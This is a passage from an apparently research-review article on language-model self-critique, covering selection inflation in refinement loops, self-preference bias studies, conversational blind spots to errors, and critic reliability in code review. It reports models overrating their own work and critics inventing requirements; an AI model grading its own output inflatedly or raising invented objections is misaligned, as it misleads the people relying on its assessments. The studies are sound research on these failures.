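Selection can explain most of the growth down the columns. With noise of 1.8 points, selection would raise DeepSeekMoE's bias from 14.8 to 16.7, 17.4, 18.0 and 18.5, close to the observed values. Explaining LLaMA2-7B's growth would require noise of about 6 points, and its bias rose faster at first and then flattened. That much noise is plausible because overlooking a single major error moves the score by 5 points, and the flattening is expected on a scale that ends at 0. Selection doesn't explain Mixtral's drop at four candidates, which may be chance, or Mixtral may have picked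 some translations that really were better.

This explanation does not account for the first row. The models had only one candidate, so there was nothing to select, yet they overrated their translations by 9 to 15 points. The explanation also does not account for GPT-4's bias of 8.06 before its first revision, or for the paraphrase test, where the models did not choose among versions.

Part of that initial overrating may occur because the models are poor at telling good translations from bad ones. A scorer with this weakness gives all translations similar marks, so it overrates the bad ones and underrates the good ones. That would fit GPT-3.5, which gave nearly full marks to the worst translations. It could also explain why GPT-4 and Gemini underrated Madlad's translations, if those were better than their own.

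The cause of the growth over ten rounds of refinement is harder to identify. The loop kept the highest-scored of up to eleven versions, and choosing the highest of eleven scores inflates it by an expected 1.59 times the noise. GPT-4's own score rose by 6.4 points and Gemini's by 8.2, so noise of about 4 and 5 points could produce the whole increase. This calculation is rough, since it treats the versions as independent and ignores the upper limit of the scale. Still, the increase, which gave the paper its subtitle, is not in itself evidence that a model becomes more biased toward its own work.

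Having the model score the final drafts again would help show why their scores are inflated. The inflation due to selection would disappear if the scoring errors were random, but it would remain if the loop had found drafts whose faults the model consistently misses. The latter seems likely for at least some sentences, because the model rewrites whatever it criticizes and leaves the faults it doesn't detect.

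When a separate critic picks the best of ten drafts, its score for the winner is also inflated. Smith and Winkler recommend moving the winning score towards what one expected beforehand. A simpler precaution is to have the winner scored by someone who took no part in choosing it. Training on the winners can make the problem worse. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that pushing a learned score ever higher eventually lowers true quality.

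### Measurements on newer models

The finding has two parts, that models overrate their own work and that repetition makes this worse, and later work has mostly tested them separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models became steadily more overconfident over rounds of self-improvement, with a widening gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Overconfidence is a different measure from self-bias, but this result is consistent with repetition making self-bias worse.

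*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) has the most recent figures on overrating. Seven models each produced complete projects, from downloading the data to writing a short paper, and revised them twice after grading. All seven also graded all the final submissions. The table compares the grade each model gave its own work with the average grade from the other six.

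| Model | Own mark minus others' average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

The average is about +9, but the three models whose work the others rated best or nearly best all marked themselves down. So it's no longer safe to assume that a strong model overrates its own work.

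These differences also reflect how generously each model grades in general. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were the strictest graders of all submissions, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were the most generous. The strong models also had little room to overrate themselves, because the other models already gave Opus 5.5's final projects an average of 94%. Finally, the comparison relies on the opinions of other models, which could all be wrong about the same fault.

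Alexander also measured grading noise. When the same grader marked the same final submission three times, the marks differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the score changes between rounds were no larger than this variation. The noise did not affect which version survived, because each revision replaced the previous one regardless of score. If the loop had kept the higher-scored version instead, the result would often have depended on chance.

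*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares where a model ranks its own answer to a medical question with where outside judges rank it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after the study adjusted for generous scoring and the order of the answers. A ranking leaves more room for bias than a mark near the top of a scale. The two results are compatible, because a strict grader can mark its own work down and still rank it too high among competing answers. The next section considers whether it does so because it wrote the answer.

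Overrating matters most when a model decides for itself when to stop, as models could in the checklist experiment by Lee and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose slightly after its first revision, then stayed the same for the remaining three turns. GPT-4.1's fell from 23.4% to 21.9% and then barely moved. Both models had apparently almost stopped making useful changes while nearly four fifths of their answers still failed. Poor self-assessment may not be the only cause, since the questions didn't always reveal what the checklists required.

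Models also differ greatly in how readily they accept their own revisions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and decided whether to adopt each draft. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts, often because it doubted that the change was a real improvement, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%. Such strictness guards against needless changes, but it doesn't remove the inflation from selection, because a model that discards three drafts for every one it keeps has more chances to keep a draft that scored well by luck.

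## Whether authorship is the cause

A model can criticise its own draft badly for reasons that have nothing to do with having written it. There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true at once:

- Favouritism: the model prefers its own text to equally good text by someone else.
- The conversation: the draft is part of the model's own reply, and the model tends to continue what it has started instead of questioning it.
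- Missing knowledge: the model can't see the error because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented it.

In the order for 24 pens, the draft added the discount to the price. If this was a slip that the model then carried on from, the same model would probably notice it on seeing the four lines in a new session. If the model doesn't know how discounts work, it will approve line 3 wherever it reads it. The explanations therefore make different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the session or the critic:

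| If the cause is | Same model, new session | Another model with the same knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Better criticism, but only if the model doesn't recognise its own text | Better criticism |
| The conversation | Better criticism | Better criticism |
| Missing knowledge | No improvement | No improvement |

If missing knowledge is the main cause, a new critic will help only if it knows more than the generator.

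### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error in two places to separate the effect of where the error appears in the conversation from the effect of missing knowledge. In one version, the user asks a question and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with a wrong answer. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer was 3. The model ended its reply without comment when the 3 was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's turn.

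A model that corrects the user's 3 must know better, so missing knowledge can't explain why it leaves the 3 in its own turn alone. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it by how often the model reaches the right final answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the faulty solution was in the user's turn, but only 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was 97% (1 − 1.9/65.2).

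The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table gives their average accuracy. Its last column comes from a further test, in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Type of problem | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
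| School maths, planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, errors by another model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models differed far more than the averages suggest. On the one-step questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have had the knowledge they needed. But it does hint that something is wrong. Because every draft in the benchmark contains an error, the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. About half of the one-step questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is smaller, so changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. The maths problems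 don't have this two-answer limitation, and "Wait" helped a great deal there too.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write or select example answers prefer ones without mistakes, so the data contains few answers in which a mistake is followed by a correction. In five common collections of examples, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other, partly because those examples are much longer.

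A training experiment supports this explanation more directly. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Its accuracy on school maths when the error was in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, although over 98% of the training examples came from non-mathematical sources.

Changing a model's internal activity had a similar effect. Tsui showed two small models the same error in their own turn and in the user's turn, and measured how their internal activity differed. Tsui then subtracted that difference while the models processed errors in their own turn. At the strongest setting, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. The text was the same with and without the subtraction, so the model's internal record of whose turn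 it is evidently affects whether it corrects an error.

Models that reason at length had little or no blind spot. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3% with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. The leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor estimate for them.

The experiment is good evidence for the conversation explanation, but it does not test authorship, because the models had not written the errors in either version. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the effect of conversational role. The experiment also does not test self-criticism as developers use it. Nobody asked these models to check anything, so a model had to interrupt itself to correct an error in its own turn. In a refinement loop, a new message asks the model to find faults, which may already remove much of the blind spot.

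### Errors the model really made

Moving errors into the user's turn had greatly helped models correct planted errors, but the result was very different when Tsui used errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When two small Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B were shown their own wrong answers in the user's turn, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

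The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. It reached the right answer on 57.6% of the harder maths problems when another model's error was in the user's turn, but on only 6.4% of 172 problems when the error was its own. The two sets differ in difficulty, and leaving out the olympiad-level problems raises the 6.4% to 12.5%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the errors were chosen. A planted error can be on a problem the model would normally solve, while a natural error is always on one it got wrong.

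Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, since it may have known enough to correct some of the others. But some of the successes may be lucky second attempts. The models were small, and a stronger one might catch more of its own errors when they are presented as someone else's. Still, for the three models tested, missing knowledge fits the results much better than the conversation does.

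A study of reasoning about sound recordings also fits this explanation. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models judge each step in 3,872 chains of reasoning written by six models. Four of those six judged their own chains less accurately than other models' chains, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the best open critics in the study. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning and its criticism may fail in the same ways. For example, a model that mistakes a violin for a cello while answering may well make the same mistake while checking.

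Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1 were also among the better models at answering the questions. As with the stronger models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, their remaining errors may have been unusually hard for any critic to spot. Comparing how well these two models and other critics judged the same chains would show whether the models that wrote them were at a particular disadvantage.

### Review in a fresh session

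Opening a new session is the easiest way to take a draft out of its conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them in four ways, three times each. The table shows the averages. The last column, F1, combines the other two into a score that is high only when both are high.

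| Review | Planted errors found | Reported faults that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that a new session given only the draft beat all three alternatives. A later reanalysis did not support two of these advantages. The original tests used only the first of the three runs. The new session scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

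Song also could not confirm that the model had written 92% of the fault descriptions in the third run of first reviews in the same session, because the script that wrote the result files already contained them word for word. This run had an unusually low score. Without it, the new session's lead was not statistically significant over either a first review in the same session (p = 0.26) or a new session that included the request (p = 0.057). Both leads would have been significant with the run included.

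Reviews in a new session still beat second reviews in the same session (p = 0.004), though the two were level in the third run. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, and the program matched reviews to the planted errors by comparing them with Korean descriptions of the errors. Song can't say which set of reviews the language difference favoured.

The difference between a review in a new session and a first review in the old one was only 1.5 points, which suggests that the conversation was not the main obstacle. The second review may have done badly because the model could see its first review and took the request to look again as a reason to report weaker complaints. By the matching program's count, the model missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition. Opening a new session therefore left most of the problem unsolved, though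 a test with 30 drafts could have missed a modest benefit.

### Accepting a correction

A model that favoured its own text might also reject a sound correction to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with requirements that a program can check, such as writing everything in capital letters or including a certain word. The program identified 85 drafts that broke a requirement. For each draft, it also confirmed that an edit fixed the fault without breaking any other requirement.

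The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation that presented the text simply as a draft. Neither model was told that the edit was correct.

Authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). It is also in the opposite direction from the one that favouritism or a tendency to defend the existing conversation would produce, since either would have made authors reject more edits.

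The main weakness is that the author and the fresh reader were different models, and some models are stricter than others. Authors from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits, while the rate for fresh readers ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were reading. Strict readers could therefore have hidden some favouritism among the authors. A small pilot avoided this by showing the same model a draft labelled either as its own or as another model's. The model accepted 44.3% of edits when the draft was labelled as its own and 43.5% when it was labelled as another model's. However, the pilot covered only 11 drafts, and the model hadn't written them in that conversation.

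Guey and Bougault also looked at the reasons authors gave for rejecting edits. In 38 of 39 cases, the reason was that the edit was inadequate or broke something else. One objection, for example, was that an edit included the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the remaining case, the reason was a preference for the original. A model's stated reason isn't necessarily the real one, but at least some of these objections were reasonable, because the program checked only the listed requirements.

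Guey and Bougault chose mid-range models because the strongest ones rarely fail such requirements. The test also provides little evidence about style or argument, where there is more room for taste. And accepting a correction doesn't show that an author could have found the error itself, so the result supports self-revision more than self-criticism.

### Preferring one's own answer

Most of the evidence for favouritism comes from experiments in which models judge finished texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, more strongly the better they were at recognising their own text. Researchers usually cite this result as evidence of self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output over another's of equal or better quality.

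A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was legitimate because their answers were more often right. Harmful preference, where a model favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions where the model did badly.

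That pattern is also what missing knowledge would produce. A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They first measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again:

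self-preference = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

For example, on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-70B's probability of choosing its own wrong answer averaged 46.8%, while its probability of choosing other models' wrong answers was about 39.5%. Only the difference of 7.3 points was due to whose answer it was. Without the control, the whole 46.8% would count as unjustified self-preference.

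Across 37,448 comparisons, poor judgement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This reversal depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior, but it removes much of the support for the best-known example of self-preference.

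*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a much larger effect with more recent models. Its judges decided whether an answer met each requirement on a list, and the requirements could be checked automatically. When a program written by GPT-5 failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed it about 20 times as often as it passed failing programs by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. On simple writing requirements like those that Guey and Bougault used, only two of the twelve judges clearly favoured themselves.

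The judges worked outside the original conversation, so the conversation can't explain the 20-fold ratio. Missing knowledge could explain much of it. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it may write the wrong program and then misjudge the test for the same reason. Weaker models also fail on problems that GPT-5 understands, and it will catch those failures. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty and judge quality, but the 20-fold ratio doesn't compare failures on the same tests. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used would show how much of the ratio comes from authorship.

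Favouritism also does not require a model to recognise its own work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that a judge tends to give higher scores to text that resembles what it would have written, because it assigns such text a higher probability. If so, it would also favour similar text by a related model, and Pombal and colleagues found comparable results for models from the same family. Hiding the author's name or starting a new session would not remove this kind of bias.

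### Where authorship has been shown to matter

The control used by Roytburg and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on individual tasks. The table shows how much more likely judges were to choose their own inferior answer than another model's. A negative number means they were less likely to choose their own.

| Task | Excess preference for own answer, in points | Models with a significant preference |
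|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | −12.6 to +23.3 | 7 of 11 |
| Programming | −0.4 to +10.3 | 7 of 11 |
| Competition maths | −5.1 to +20.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Questions that invite false answers | +9.1 to +12.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Translation | +3.1 to +8.1 | 3 of 3 |
| News summaries | −22.8 to −17.8 | 0 of 2 |

Authorship therefore matters in some kinds of judging, usually by less than 15 points. The larger preferences are mostly found in larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B on the knowledge questions and Qwen2.5-72B in maths, although the maths figure comes from only 20 problems. Even these differences may partly reflect a preference for familiar text. All of these models are older than GPT-5. For open-ended tasks such as translation, other models decided which answer was worse.

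Nobody has shown the same effect for accepting a verified correction, where models that wrote the answer were no more resistant than other models. These experiments also do not show it for writing a critique, the task that matters for the third premise. A judge that slightly favours its own answer when choosing between two might still list that answer's errors accurately. To test this, researchers could ask a model to criticise its own drafts and other models' drafts with the same errors, all in new sessions, and count the errors it misses in each set.

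Until someone does this, the evidence supports the third premise better as a claim about knowledge than as one about authorship. Models often criticise their own work badly, but much of the evidence suggests that they would also criticise someone else's work badly if it contained the same mistake. A developer can get some idea of the cause by having the generator review a sample of its known errors in a new session. If it still misses most of them, the conversation isn't the main problem, and a different critic is most likely to help if it knows something the generator doesn't.

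## How often model-written critiques are right

The fourth premise is that the critic is reliable. A critic can miss an error, raise a false alarm, or make a complaint that is true but trivial. In the order for 24 pens, a critic that approves the draft has missed that it adds the discount instead of subtracting it. A critic that wants the discount applied to delivery too has raised a false alarm, because the offer covers only the pens. A critic that asks for a euro sign after each figure is right, but the customer would still get a bill for 91.40 euros instead of 62.60.

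Tests of critics often measure recall, the share of real errors that the critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A critic that flags everything as an error has perfect recall but poor precision.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts and 30 of them are wrong. The critic flags 70% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones. The reviser then repairs 60% of the flagged wrong drafts and spoils 25% of the flagged right ones. The second column of figures gives the results for the same critic and reviser with a better generator, which writes 5 wrong drafts in 100.

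| | 30 drafts wrong | 5 drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 21 | 3.5 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Right drafts flagged | 14 | 19 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Accuracy before revision | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy after revision | 79.1% | 92.4% |

The loop helps the first generator but harms the second. The second makes fewer errors, so the critic's precision falls from 60% (21 of 35 flags) to 16% (3.5 of 22.5), even though the critic is no worse.

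In the terms of Reitich's formula, the correction rate here is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the corruption rate is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If p is the share of drafts that start out right, the loop breaks even when

(1 − p) × 0.42 = p × 0.05

This gives p = 0.42 / 0.47, or about 89%. Above that accuracy, this critic and reviser do more harm than good.

Splitting each rate into the critic's part and the reviser's part helps a developer decide what to improve. For the generator that is already right 95% of the time, a critic that caught every error but still raised false alarms on 20% of correct drafts would lower accuracy to 93.3%. Cutting false alarms to 5%, with recall still at 70%, would raise accuracy to 95.9%.

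The calculation assumes that the reviser leaves unflagged drafts alone. A reviser that rewrites every draft could also spoil correct drafts that the critic approved, and might fix some wrong ones that the critic missed. Trivial complaints count as flags if they send a correct draft back for revision, so even an accurate critique can do damage.

### Critics that help people

In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They showed up to eight of these critiques to paid evaluators who were looking for flaws. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Evaluators found these flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

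The extra criticism was about as sound as the rest. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when evaluators had the model's help and 73% when they had none. The 71% describes criticisms that evaluators chose to submit after reading the model's suggestions, so it doesn't measure how often the model alone is right. In a separate comparison, people found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human-written ones.

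Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had any flaw, and describe a flaw. Its judgements reflected more information about the flaws than its critiques did, so a model can sometimes detect that a draft is poor without producing a critique that says why. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

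Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on code written by ChatGPT, into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They also tested it on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already reported.

In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code only checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass, and CriticGPT caught this flaw. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

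Evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural bugs. The natural bugs were easier for people, as expected, since a person had already found each one.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments, and could edit or delete them, wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT produced by itself. In a refinement loop without a person, no one removes these false alarms, so they all reach the reviser.

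Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length to trade one against the other, but did not know which balance was best. The break-even calculation suggests that the best balance depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how much damage the reviser does.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. That is useful to a company cleaning up its training data, but the other three quarters of the reports were wrong, minor or unconvincing. Precision was probably low because most of these answers really were good, as in the second column of the table above.

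### A correct verdict with a poor critique

Rating critiques by hand is expensive, so several benchmarks use a shortcut. CriticBench counts a critique as good if it reaches the correct verdict on whether the draft is right. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate a sample of these critiques. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases. People rated 68% of the critiques with a correct verdict as good, compared with 78% of those with a wrong verdict, so in that sample a correct verdict was no sign of a useful critique.

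CriticEval, another benchmark from 2024, scores feedback (the analysis in a critique) separately from correction (the quality of a revision). A critique can therefore score well without leading to a better draft.

*RealCritic* scores a critique by the correction it produces. The critic reads a solution to a maths or multiple-choice problem, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. If the new answer is right, the critique counts as good. Among the models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved the most when criticising other models' solutions and was the only one that improved its own.

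This is closer to what a refinement loop needs, but it mixes criticism with problem-solving. A strong model could ignore the draft, solve the problem from scratch and get full marks for a worthless critique. Tang and colleagues adjusted the instructions and added a check to prevent this. But the critic still does the revising, so researchers would have to give a strong model's critique to a weaker generator to find out whether it helps.

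### Critics in 2026

All of those scores are out of date, because newer models miss far fewer errors in short pieces of code. The clearest figures come from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested 12 models on code that describes electronic circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, with one module in each pair that passes a simulation test and one that fails it. In most pairs, the failure comes from a real mistake by a language model. The critic saw the specification and one module at a time, and had to say, without running the module, whether it was correct.

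The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies the break-even formula with the same reviser as before, which fixes 60% of flagged wrong drafts and makes 25% of flagged right ones wrong.

| Critic | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 95% |
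| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 80% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so they differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. GPT-4.1 missed almost no bugs, yet its break-even point is as low as that of Llama 3.3, which missed a quarter of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 would be safe to use with almost any generator on this task. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

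The false alarms had three common causes. Some critics misapplied a rule of the programming language, some objected to legal but unfashionable constructs, and others invented requirements, for example about timing, that the specification did not contain. Invented requirements are especially a problem when the critic stands in for a user, because the reviser can't distinguish them from what the user wants.

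Asking the same critic several times did not help. When Mahmud drew five verdicts from each of three models, each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so a majority vote did not correct the errors. A second round with the same critic would probably repeat most of its false alarms too.

Changing the order of the critic's output helped much more. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict before its reason. In 15 cases, the reason contradicted the verdict, as when Gemma 4 labeled a module correct and then explained why it was faulty. Putting the reason first and telling the model to trace the logic step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. That instruction did not help when the verdict still came first.

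That may explain why *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found that models rejected even more correct code when the prompt was more elaborate. Extra instructions may do little good, or some harm, if the model has already committed to a verdict.

An audit of 1,309 correctly rejected modules found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 was the exception, rejecting 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41% of them. The judges were mostly other models, although a person checked every explanation they labelled false.

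Tests with planted errors can make critics look better than they are. Mahmud compared real mistakes with artificial ones, such as a swapped operator, on 42 of the circuit designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real mistakes but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Faulty labels can make critics look worse than they are. Six pairs that Mahmud removed had accounted for half of the bugs counted as missed. In each pair, the module labelled faulty worked correctly and had failed only because of a quirk of the simulator.

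### Harder errors and longer texts

Recall is much lower when an error is hard to see. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect that a legal citation does not support the claim it accompanies. They almost always detected citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Models often accepted a page because it was about the same topic. More careful instructions raised recall, but also made the models reject more valid citations.

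Research papers give a critic more text to search and more to criticize. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors, including false claims and faulty reasoning, in papers from eight fields. The best system, which used GPT-5.5 to check one passage at a time, caught 71.6% of them.

The same system wrote an average of 16 comments on highly regarded papers and 22 on poorly regarded ones. The difference suggests that the comments partly reflect real problems, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many were correct. In a public version of the system, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. They complained most often about false alarms and trivial points.

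False alarms would matter less if the critic labelled them as minor. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of model-written reviews of papers, found that every flaw the systems invented was minor. One system also reported 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. A developer could therefore send only the critical comments to the reviser. This might not work everywhere, since each false alarm in the circuit test was a claim that the whole module failed its specification.

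Some models have the opposite problem and object too rarely. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. The models noticed 49% of the false premises and objected to only 0.55% of matching requests that had nothing wrong with them. These models had to raise the problem unprompted, whereas a critic is told to judge a draft. That difference probably explains much of the contrast with the code reviewers, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

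The trade-off also appears between models given the same task. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code review benchmark with somewhat older models, GPT-4o invented problems at the lowest rate, 19%, while a Llama model's rate was 42%. The models that found the most real problems also tended to invent more than the cautious ones. Tyen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their puzzle experiments, where GPT-4 and other models looked for the first wrong step.

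### What developers do with the comments

Companies that use critics at work tend to put precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its engineers' proposed changes. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

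Suppose a true report of a serious bug saves an hour, checking any report takes 5 minutes, and a false report wastes another 10 minutes. The report is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being true. A report of a typo that would save 2 minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly true, because checking it takes 5 minutes. The formula therefore penalises trivial complaints as well as false ones.

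The main evidence on how such critics perform in daily work is how developers respond to their comments. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three commercial tools in public GitHub projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 review conversations. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports how the company's engineers responded to its review product.

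| Source | What counts as acceptance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% (human reviewers: 56.5%) |
| Anthropic | Engineers did not mark the finding as incorrect | More than 99% |

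These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. An engineer who ignores a finding has not marked it incorrect, and a developer can close a discussion without changing anything. Anthropic's tool may also be unusually precise, since its agents check suspected bugs before reporting them. Its reviews cost $15 to $25 on average and take about 20 minutes, far more than most refinement loops could spend on one draft.

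Acceptance rates can overstate or understate how often comments are correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions still marked as unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had in fact accepted the comment. In 67, the developer said the comment was incorrect, and in 112, that the code was meant to work that way. Other developers put the change off or passed it to a colleague. These reasons may not be typical, because about 93% of unresolved comments received no reply.

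In the 112 cases of intended design, as with the vegan recipe, the critic probably lacked a fact that only the user knew.

A later change to the flagged code is also weak evidence that a critique was right. ByteDance tracks how often developers modify the lines its automated reviewer flagged, but *BitsAI-CR* (2025) acknowledges that this doesn't show that the comment caused the change. The change may also fail to fix the problem. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity that is not positive but accepts −3. Reformatting the line alters it without changing what it does. A later edit makes the function reject −3, the reviewer's example, but it still accepts 0, so the fault remains.

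Alenezi built artificial revision histories around such cases. In these histories, a rule that treated a comment as settled once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the states where the fault was still present. Because the programs were small and the cases were included deliberately, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects.

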